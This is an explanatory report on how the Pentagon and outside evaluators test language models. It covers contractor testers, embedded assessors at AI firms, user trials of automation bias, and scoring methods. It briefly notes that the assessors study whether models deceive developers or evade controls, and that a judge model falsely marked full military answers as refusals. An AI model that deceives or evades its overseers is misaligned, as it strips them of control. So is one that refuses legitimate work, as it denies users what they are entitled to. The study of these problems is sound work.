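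June's presidential memorandum tells agencies to prevent unapproved changes to models that personnel rely on. The rest is largely up to contracting officers, few of whom have bought a language model before. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that agencies, including the Pentagon, were not systematically collecting what their buyers had learned about contract terms such as data rights and testing. If an officer in one command negotiates a good testing clause, the next command to buy the same model may therefore not benefit from it.

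The Pentagon has some bargaining power. Its January 2026 strategy calls for models free of vendor usage policies that might limit lawful military work, a more contentious demand than asking a vendor to keep an old version available.

### Contractors as testers

If the government lacks the staff, it can hire a company. In 2024 the CDAO gave Scale AI, a San Francisco firm that prepares training data for AI developers, a one-year contract to work out how to test language models for military use. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* reported that defence personnel would help write pairs of prompts and responses, and that several layers of reviewers would check that each response was as good as one from a competent person in the military. Scale would withhold these pairs and test existing models on them.

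Scale would use the results to write a model card for each model. Officials wanted to automate as much as possible so they could get a first impression of each new model as it arrived. They also wanted models in use to eventually send a signal when they went outside the subjects Scale had tested them on.

The design was sensible because the government paid, its own people helped choose the test cases, and the developers were not supposed to see them. Its weakness was Scale's business ties to AI developers. DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia among Scale's partners, and Meta bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

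Nothing in DefenseScoop's account suggests that Scale favoured a partner or passed on a test case, but its position still creates risks. A company that hopes to sell more training data to a vendor has a reason not to embarrass that vendor. Its employees could also raise the vendor's score without copying any test questions. An employee who spends the spring writing military test questions, and knows that the test is full of contradictory casualty reports, could spend the summer writing training examples about such reports for the vendor.

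Federal law bars a contractor that helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for judging it. It is unclear whether supplying training data for a base model counts as helping to develop the brigade's assistant. The vendor might argue that the data went into a general product long before the Army made any request. A contract could settle the matter by requiring the tester to list its AI clients, keep separate staff for testing, and sell no training data on the tested subjects for a year or two.

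A ban could also be too strict. A firm that gave up all commercial work might struggle to hire the people who know best how language models fail, since they often learned it by training them. One alternative is the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose Systems and Analyses Center is a federally funded research centre. It already analyses test results for the director's office and manages its test data, so it could plausibly serve as the trusted agent. Its weakness is that it depends on the government. The two months without test data came from a stoppage of the kind of support it provides, and GAO raised the question of whether the Pentagon should have its own data repository instead of relying on the institute's.

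### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Two of the companies that make base models have recently given outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six METR staff and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

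Anthropic can still require redactions, and it used that right almost at once. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studying how much AI was speeding up its research. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

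Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but these reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the later team had seen a great deal of raw data. Greater access can lead to more redactions because reviewers see more that the company wants to keep secret.

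The later team still reached a conclusion that Anthropic might not have chosen. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public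 information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has a larger pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish anything that rests on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

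The rule about conversations would badly weaken an operational test. Testers will learn much of what they know about a staff assistant from users' remarks, such as a watch officer's admission of having stopped reading the drafts after midnight. Such a remark might never appear in the report if the contractor had to confirm it first.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, that this kind of work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

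The four parts of independence compare as follows:

| | Test director's office | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The public, through the Pentagon's budget | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who chooses the tests? | The service's test agency, with the director's approval | METR, using internal data and interviews | Transluce, within the access OpenAI allows |
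| Who sees the results first? | The agency and the director's staff | METR, then Anthropic before publication | Transluce, then OpenAI before publication |
| Who can publish? | The director, who reports to Congress | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models |

These assessors mostly investigate whether a model might deceive its developers or evade their controls, and whether anyone would notice. They do not test whether a tired captain makes better decisions with its help. The brigade would therefore learn little about its assistant from a favorable METR report, particularly since the contractor fine-tunes the model afterwards, which changes the weights.

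The access itself would be useful to military testers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who examine only the finished model miss problems that arise earlier in development and don't see the company's own procedures. For the staff assistant, a tester inside the vendor's offices could search the training text for leaked test cases and confirm which version was running on the server. A government tester can keep the vendor's secrets in a restricted annex and let the defence committees read it. Transluce's unredacted findings, by contrast, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

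## What do trials with representative users show that model tests miss?

A withheld set of reports can show how often the brigade's assistant writes a faulty draft, but the commander doesn't read the drafts. A watch officer corrects each one first, so the commander sees only the errors that the model makes and the officer misses. If the model gets a share $e$ of its drafts wrong and officers catch a share $c$ of the faulty ones, the share of faulty summaries that reach the commander is

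$$e(1 - c)$$

Suppose the assistant's first version is wrong in 10 percent of drafts. Officers learn to be wary of it and catch 60 percent of the faulty drafts, so 4 percent of all drafts reach the commander with errors. The contractor then delivers a model that is wrong in 6 percent of drafts. The officers see fewer mistakes, check less carefully and catch only 20 percent of the faulty drafts, so 4.8 percent of all drafts now get through with errors. A test of the model alone would show the 40 percent drop in faulty drafts but miss the 20 percent rise in faulty summaries reaching the commander. The officers would have to catch a third of the new model's faulty drafts to keep the share that gets through at 4 percent.

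These numbers are invented, and a better model might not have this effect. If the catch rate had fallen only to 40 percent, the new version would have let through 3.6 percent, which is an improvement. But there is evidence that people check good tools less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

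Operational testers therefore need to judge the user and the system together. The Department of Defense's AI test manual requires this for the systems it covers, and its list of things to examine would also suit a language model. Testers must examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's behavior, including when it performs outside the expected range, and whether the instructions given to users are good enough.

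### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on automated advice. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a watch officer doesn't notice that a casualty report is missing from the draft. It also leads to errors of commission, when people act on bad advice, as when the officer passes on the word "intact" for a destroyed bridge. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under heavy mental load. Staff in a combat headquarters at three in the morning are under that kind of load.

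People can also trust a tool too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a pilot in an earlier experiment with AI assistants in fighter cockpits who switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced that it was dangerous. A trial that measured only over-reliance would not detect this problem.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether soldiers are more prone to these errors than civilians. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target identification task. Each cadet made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same experiment. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they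 were less prone to automation bias than the public.

This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of how staff in a brigade headquarters would behave. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the cadets were not at the end of a night shift. They also identified the target before seeing any advice, whereas a watch officer reads the draft first and may never form an independent view of what happened. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training made the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

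Physicians benefit considerably from language models but still accept some bad advice from them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly unaided and 82.6 percent with a model's help. Changes to their answers that helped outnumbered those that hurt by nearly five to one. But when physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer only 64.6 percent of the time.

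The physicians also rated whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. When they judged that the sources did, they adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, against 34 percent when they did not, but they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time, against 92 percent. Part of this difference may arise because physicians who already like an answer are readier to see support in its source. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which showing sources helped people reject wrong suggestions. If the contractor added source passages to the staff assistant's screen without changing the drafts, a model test would give the same score, so testers would have to try the screen with officers to learn whether the passages helped.

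A trial with members of the public found the largest gap between a model's score and its users'. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, randomly assigned 1,298 people to work on medical scenarios with one of three language models or, in the control group, with any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. Simulated patients did not predict these failures, so a contractor who replaced the watch officers with a second language model would probably miss some of what a real trial finds.

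### A trial for the staff assistant

Suppose the operational test agency brings in 24 watch officers from brigades that had no part in developing the assistant. The officers have the rank and experience of the people who will use it, and they bring the sergeants who normally work beside them. Whether 24 is enough depends on how small a difference the Army needs to detect.

An Army instructor gives the officers the training that a brigade would get, perhaps a two-hour class and a printed guide. The contractor's engineers stay out of the room. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on ways to put users on guard, including a general warning that the AI makes mistakes and a description of the patterns in its failures. The class should use whichever of these two the Army will really teach. The officers then practise until they stop getting faster.

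Each officer then works one session with the assistant and one without it. In the session without it, officers write summaries the way their headquarters does now, with the usual templates and help. They can't summarise the same reports twice, because they would remember them, so the testers prepare two sets of batches, A and B, of similar difficulty. Six officers follow each of these sequences:

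| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without the assistant | Set B with it |
| 2 | Set B without the assistant | Set A with it |
| 3 | Set A with the assistant | Set B without it |
| 4 | Set B with the assistant | Set A without it |

This arrangement is called counterbalancing. Suppose the assistant saves 10 minutes a batch, and officers are 5 minutes faster in their second session because they have settled in. If everyone worked without the assistant first, it would appear to save 15 minutes. With counterbalancing, groups 1 and 2, who start without the assistant, show a saving of 15 minutes and groups 3 and 4 a saving of 5, which average to the correct 10. The method gives the wrong answer if one order affects the second session differently from the other, for instance if officers who start with the assistant copy its layout afterwards when they write by hand.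 Testers can check for this by comparing the first sessions alone, though the result is less precise.

Trial conditions should be hard enough to show what happens when officers are busy. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), a data scientist at a defence contractor, suggests varying the deadline from shorter to longer than typical, and the mental load from low to extremely high. O'Brien also warns that users may become less careful about checking facts. The agency could give the officers 30 minutes for some batches and 12 for others, interrupt them with radio calls, and run sessions through the night.

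In ordinary sessions the model may make too few mistakes to measure how well officers catch them. The agency therefore adds a third session. Testers correct the assistant's drafts beforehand, then put one error into two of every ten. If each of 24 officers reviews ten drafts, the trial has 48 planted errors, and 29 catches would give a rate of about 60 percent. The errors should resemble ones the model has really made, such as a missing casualty report, a wrong grid reference or three vehicles counted as six. Because testers know exactly what is wrong with each altered draft, it is also far easier to score than an ordinary summary.

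The correct drafts in that session matter too, because an officer who distrusts everything will catch every planted error but save no time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested features that make users stop and think before they accept a model's work. Participants reviewed AI drafts for five projects, of which three contained errors and two did not. The researchers counted accepting a flawed draft as over-reliance and rejecting a sound one as under-reliance.

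A watch officer would soon be on guard if three drafts out of five contained errors. The staff assistant's trial has errors in two drafts out of ten, which is still a higher rate than the better model's in service, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. The testers can reduce this problem by first giving the officers a long run of drafts without errors.

To measure task success, the agency might give each finished summary to an officer playing the commander and ask which bridges are usable, how many soldiers are wounded and where the enemy is. The answers show whether the headquarters is better informed, which is a better measure of effectiveness than the quality of the prose.

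Testers should time the work from the arrival of the reports to the officer's approval of the summary. A model that writes a draft in five seconds has saved little if checking it takes 20 minutes. Approval in 40 seconds is also a bad sign, because the officer cannot have compared the draft with the reports. Testers therefore need the catch rate to interpret the times.

To measure workload, testers can give officers a questionnaire after each session and record how quickly the officers answer the radio while they work. The AI test manual calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could extend to heart rate or eye movements. Eye tracking could also show whether an officer opened the original reports and read them.

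### The Air Force's experiments

The Air Force has run similar trials, though not with a staff assistant. In 2025 it held three two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers built AI tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, tried them in simulated combat.

In the first event, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar scenario with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's initial results. With AI, the staff made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, and the machines' error rate was on par with the humans'. Because everyone worked without AI first, practice accounts for some of the gain,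 but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase in speed.

The second event, in July, tested how crews choose a weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so officers did not have to read them all, which would have taken 50 minutes per problem at ten seconds each. The useful figure is how long a person takes to choose a sound solution.

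Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave The War Zone a more cautious account. The software took about 8 seconds to propose plans and the operators 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans were not viable. As an example, he described a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An experienced battle manager would probably notice that at once, but a slightly wrong fuel estimate would be harder to spot. The published accounts don't give the share of bad plans that operators caught.

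DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reported that the companies' teams often sat next to the battle managers during the 45-minute runs and used the managers' comments to improve the software. This is a good way to build a tool, but in an operational test it would let the developers coach the users, and the configuration would change between runs.

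Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that at the third event, in September, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans, which took about 19 minutes to produce. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants knew only air operations, and the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. They had some 20 pages of new material to absorb and often forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data in advance so that its software could read it.

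The comparison also favored the tools by setting the best of several against the humans' overall result. More importantly, it compared machines with people, whereas a commander deciding whether to adopt a tool needs to know how the same trained crew performs with and without it, on problems that crew would really face.

Henley also reports that the operators began the third event sceptical and trusted the tools more as it went on. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. The Air Force presents the growth in trust as a success, and it may be one, since operators can't benefit from a tool they refuse to use. But in the worked example, growing trust cancels out the better model's advantage. The Air Force would need to plant errors early and late in an event to learn whether its operators had become better judges of the tools or only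 less suspicious of them.

A follow-up in May 2026 chained three tools. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons to them and the third proposed plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain said that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Chaining makes the user's job harder because errors accumulate across the tools and the officer may see only the final plan. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time.

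It would be unfair to judge these events as operational tests, because they were meant to answer mostly developmental questions. Ohlund told Osborn (2026) that the 2025 series was meant to find out whether AI was ready, how much more development industry's tools needed, and how good the AI was. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools in the third event was ready for operational use. The Air Force already has the simulators, the operators and a research team that records the operators' workload. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, officials describe a later sprint in which software compared crews' baseline and tool-assisted runs in real time. The same facilities could host a proper trial if testers counterbalanced the order of the runs, planted errors and kept developers out of the room.

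### Chatbots in military medicine

In the autumn of 2024, the Pentagon's AI office and a nonprofit called Humane Intelligence also asked more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts to look directly for faults in three well-known language models by using them to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. Summarising clinical notes is much like summarising a night's reports, since in both cases a busy professional relies on a short text that may leave something out.

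According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases* (2025), the organisers hid the models' names so that reputations would not influence the results, and participants used fictional cases instead of real patients' records. The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic bias. Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) says the findings will help shape policy, but officials have shared few details.

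The 200 participants produced 800 findings, about four each, but calculating an error rate requires knowing how many exchanges they had. They were also deliberately looking for faults, and a busy clinician would look less hard, so the exercise could not show how many of those faults clinicians would miss during normal work.

This kind of hunt is still a good first stage for a user trial, because people who know the work can find faults that engineers would not think to look for. The organisers planned to turn the results into datasets for testing future products. For the staff assistant, the test agency could invite experienced watch officers to spend a week trying to make it fail, then seed the main trial's drafts with the errors they found. The main trial would need different officers, since the first group would already know what to look for.

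### Small trials, practice and volunteers

User trials are slow compared with automated tests. If each session lasts four hours, 24 officers working three sessions spend 288 hours on the staff assistant's trial, and the agency also has to write the batches, doctor the drafts and score the results. A computer could run the model alone through thousands of batches in that time, but the extra runs would only measure $e$ more precisely and would not measure $c$. The DASH events took two weeks each, including programming, so a trial need not delay an existing assistant by months. A sensible agency would use automated tests to reject bad versions quickly and save the officers' time for the rest.

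The officers' learning is a more difficult objection. Practice before the trial and counterbalancing during it deal with ordinary improvement at the task, but trust can keep changing for months. A trial of a few days may test officers while they are still suspicious, and six months of good drafts could make them careless. The agency could include some officers who have already used an earlier version for months. They would have habits that newcomers lack, though their trust would be based partly on a model that the brigade no longer uses.

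The agency could avoid relying on volunteers more easily than most researchers can. The clinicians in the medical exercise had expressed an interest in taking part, and 45 percent of the cadets Kahn and colleagues invited completed the survey. People who volunteer to test a chatbot probably like chatbots more than their colleagues do. An Army commander can assign a whole watch team to a test as part of its duties, including anyone who thinks the assistant is a waste of time.

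Monitoring after fielding would cover much of what a short trial misses, but the logs are easy to misread. In the worked example, officers using the first version correct 6 faulty drafts in every 100. With the better model, they catch a smaller share of the faulty drafts and correct about 1 in every 100. The model's errors have fallen by 40 percent and more faulty drafts reach the commander, but someone reading only the correction log would conclude that errors had fallen by 80 percent.

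Surveys also miss errors that officers never noticed. But officers can report that they stopped opening the original reports in the second month, or that the night shift approves drafts in bulk before the morning briefing. They are more likely to admit this if the survey is anonymous and doesn't go to their own commander.

The brigade can use an audit to find errors that watch officers missed. Each month, an officer who had no part in the original work compares a random sample of approved summaries with the reports behind them. If the log shows that watch officers corrected 3 faulty drafts among 200, and the auditor finds 9 more that they approved, the catch rate is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. The auditor will miss some errors too, so the true rate is probably a little lower. Repeating the audit would show whether officers were growing careless, but it takes up experienced officers' time,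 which the assistant was supposed to save.

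## How can an answer be scored when there is no agreed correct one?

Testers can measure how many metres a missile missed its target by, and two teams with good instruments will get nearly the same figure. Nobody can measure a summary of a night's reports that way, since two good officers would write it differently. The user trial avoided this problem by planting errors, but someone still has to score the drafts that the brigade's assistant writes on its own.

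Experts often disagree when they score such answers. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored the same AI answers to management problems, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was 0.158, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Clinicians agreed more in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), where they each wrote a scoring guide for the same patient encounter and the researchers used each guide to rank ten AI outputs. The typical agreement between two clinicians' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was between 0.38 and 0.57. Ignoring ties, two rankings with that level of agreement put 69 to 78 percent of pairs of outputs in the same order, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

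Testers therefore need a substitute for ground truth, the agreed correct answer against which they would otherwise score an output.

### Answer keys from doctrine

The easiest substitute is an exam based on doctrine, the armed forces' official guidance on how to operate. Testers write a question that a passage of doctrine answers, then use the passage as the answer key.

In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, Army analysts Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe how they evaluated TRACLM, a series of models they fine-tuned on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. They had judged the first two versions by reading their replies to a standard set of prompts, but this could not show how much fine-tuning had helped on particular tasks. So they built MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests. Four of its five military tests use short exercises on military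 text, such as choosing a missing word. The fifth has 577 questions from West Point and Army officer courses.

On the officer questions, the third TRACLM model scored 69.9 percent, nine points more than a general-purpose version of the same base model. But Llama 3 8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored 72.9 percent without any Army training. TRACLM did much better than Llama on some of the other tests, such as judging whether one sentence correctly follows another (86 percent to 59). Those tests resemble the doctrine TRACLM was trained on, so they may measure its familiarity with Army prose more than its usefulness to a staff. Some of the officer questions came from online study guides, which could have been in a base model's original training data.

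MilBench takes the five fragments to which a model assigns the highest probability of coming next, discards any that are not valid answers, and records the most probable one left, without requiring the model to write anything.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the exam method to military law and ethics. They took clauses from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, and had language models from three families turn them into three-option questions. People checked every question against its clause. The final set has 519 questions. They report testing 21 models, and the 20 in their results table scored between 81.1 and 95.4 percent. Most were small or older, so the best current models would probably do better. Refusals were rare, and the model that refused most often declined nine questions.

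Guessing inflates such scores. A model that knows 72 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 81 percent right when there are three options. The wrong options may also be easy to rule out. One question concerns an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct option allows the attack only if the harm is not excessive relative to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. Another forbids any attack that would cause civilian casualties, and the third allows the attack without restriction. Someone who knew no law could probably pick the moderate option. The question does not require deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander's legal adviser has to do.

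Reviewers independently answered a subset of the questions, and the researchers removed those on which the reviewers disagreed. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the cases on which competent people differ, which are common in staff work. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or resolve ambiguity, and they warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

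### What multiple-choice accuracy says about staff work

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on American doctrine and defence news. They then tested it on 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 written-answer questions, all based on passages held out of its training. Another language model marked the written answers.

| Model | Multiple choice (percent correct) | Written answers (overall mark out of 100) |
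|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 63.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 45.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.8 | 48.9 |
| Salute-LLM (fine-tuned) | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 66.9 |

The columns use different scales, so Salute-LLM's 59.5 is not the percentage of its written answers that were right. The order of the models is more informative. Among the six general models of its size that Park and colleagues tested, Tulu came last on multiple choice but first on written answers. An Army buyer who used the multiple-choice exam to draw up a shortlist might have rejected the one that scored highest on written answers. Two people with defence experience also marked answers to 100 of the questions, and their marks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the marking model's. But they did not mark Tulu's answers, so its lead rests on the marking model alone.

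Multiple-choice accuracy shows that a model can recognise a rule or a term when asked about it and shown the right answer among the options. This is useful for screening, since a model that confuses fuel with ammunition will write bad logistics summaries. But an exam on doctrine doesn't test whether the staff assistant can notice, without being prompted, that two of tonight's reports conflict about the bridge, decide that the conflict matters to the commander, and mention it in a page that also covers everything else.

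### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Testers can be certain of the right answer if they control the documents. O'Brien recommends asking for information that the system's document store does not contain, so that the correct response is "I don't know" or something equivalent. Suppose one battalion sends no casualty report. The draft should say that the battalion has not reported. If it gives the battalion's casualties as zero, testers can mark it wrong without consulting a panel of colonels.

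O'Brien also suggests questions based on a false assumption, where the system has to contradict the user. A watch officer might ask when the second bridge will reopen, although there is no report that it closed. Testers can also add obsolete or contradictory documents, such as last week's order alongside today's.

A useless model could get full marks on the unanswerable questions by replying "not reported" to everything. Testers should mix in questions that the documents do answer, and publish a separate score for each type. These scores measure whether the assistant invents facts and whether it finds stated ones, but not whether it puts the right facts in a one-page summary.

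### Juries of officers

For summaries and other work that needs judgment, O'Brien recommends a jury of subject-matter experts, which can accept several different answers to the same request. If the assistant writes ten different summaries of the same batch, the variation is a problem only if the jury would accept some and reject others.

The jurors need a scoring guide, or one will grade the prose and another the facts. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed example. Most of the team works at Scale AI, the Pentagon's 2024 testing contractor. They wrote ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The model writes a mission analysis, in which a staff defines its problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts divided the contents of a good analysis into 1,257 items that a grader can mark pass or fail.

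A brief earns 9 points for each critically important item, 5 for each important one and 2 for each useful detail. It loses 5 or 9 points for certain mistakes, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact. The score is the net total divided by the points available.

Suppose officers write such a guide for one batch of the staff assistant's reports, with three critical items, four important ones and two useful details, worth 51 points in all. The draft leaves out one critical item and makes one 9-point mistake. It earns 42 points and loses 9, so it scores 33 out of 51, or 65 percent. A simple count of the nine items and the mistake would give it eight out of ten, or 80 percent. The weights make the score reflect what matters to the commander, but they are opinions, so the officers should set them before seeing any drafts.

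Even with a guide, jurors disagree, and testers should measure by how much. Raw agreement is misleading because people agree by chance. Suppose two officers each pass 60 percent of drafts. If they decided at random, they would both pass 36 percent and both fail 16 percent, and so agree on 52 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get beyond that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

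If the officers agree on 72 percent of the drafts, kappa is 0.20/0.48, or about 0.42. Four qualified planners who graded 190 MA-Bench items had the same level of agreement, measured with a version of kappa for larger groups. They split two against two on 26 items, about one in seven. The items were specific pass-or-fail questions with written criteria, so a jury that gave each summary a single mark would probably disagree more.

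Poor wording caused some of the disagreement. Some items described mistakes, and a "pass" on those meant that the brief had made the mistake, which confused the graders. The staff assistant's jurors should test their guide by marking a few dozen drafts separately and then comparing results. The agency can rewrite any item that a juror has misread, but it should report the disagreement when two experienced officers understand an item and still differ. Unlike the scoring conference in a hardware test, this jury should not include the programme manager's representatives.

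The best of 20 models got 62 percent of the MA-Bench items right. Models supplied 58 percent of the required points when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that six failures in ten were omissions, but they counted only failures to include something the grading guide required, so most were always likely to be omissions. The graders also worked without the source documents, so they could easily miss a false statement that the guide had not anticipated. The staff assistant's jurors should therefore have the original reports.

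### Comparison with human work

A score of 62 percent is hard to judge because nobody has given the same task to a human staff. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a human-written brief would take a planning team a week or more. A human team might score 65 percent or 95 percent, and the Army would draw very different conclusions about the model in each case.

A one-page summary takes much less time, and the unaided sessions in the user trial already produce them. Jurors could read an aided and an unaided summary of the same batch, without knowing which was which, and choose the one they would rather give the commander. Like flying the old Apache beside the new one, this compares two alternatives directly, so jurors don't have to agree on what a perfect summary looks like.

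The comparison has two weaknesses. Jurors may prefer smoother prose, so they should answer questions about the facts before they choose. A tie means only that the aided summaries are as good as the current ones. If officers working alone leave a casualty report out of one summary in ten, an assistant that does the same will tie with them. The commander may find that rate acceptable, but the test report should state it.

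### Later outcomes

Later events sometimes show which answer was correct. By the next afternoon, engineers may have reached the bridge and found it intact. But if the night's only report said it was damaged, scoring by outcome would penalize a draft that summarized the report faithfully and reward one that said "intact" without any evidence. In an exercise, the controllers know where everything is and what each unit reported, so they can tell whether an error came from the report or from the draft.

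Outcomes are even harder to use for scoring plans, because luck plays a larger part. Suppose a good plan succeeds 70 percent of the time and a poor one 50 percent. If testers try each plan once, the good one does better only 35 percent of the time, the poor one does better 15 percent of the time, and the other half are ties. A simulator can run both plans thousands of times, but the results depend on how well it represents the enemy.

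### A language model as judge

Officers have limited time to mark drafts, but a second language model can mark thousands overnight, and military projects already use one. In *WARBENCH* (2026), for instance, experts in military law write the checklist and a model applies it. O'Brien accepts model judges for simple tasks with one right answer but suggests that human experts may be better for summaries.

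In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade free-form answers from their company's own fine-tuned military model. Such answers are closer to staff work than multiple choice is. Army officers vetted three sets of questions and reference answers, and a former Army cyber expert wrote a fourth. The military model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, equalled or beat GPT-5 in all but two of twelve comparisons. But the paper gives error rates only relative to GPT-5's, so two models that are both wrong 5 percent of the time would look the same as two that are both wrong 40 percent of the time. Some of the ties also reflect small tests. In one comparison on the 142 cyber questions, the military model made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because the difference was within the range of chance.

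Military subjects can cause a model judge to make mistakes that civilian subjects do not. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) used a model judge to count how often models refuse military questions. The judge often marked full answers as refusals, typically because the content had triggered its own safety training, so the paper had to add a first stage that searched for standard refusal phrases.

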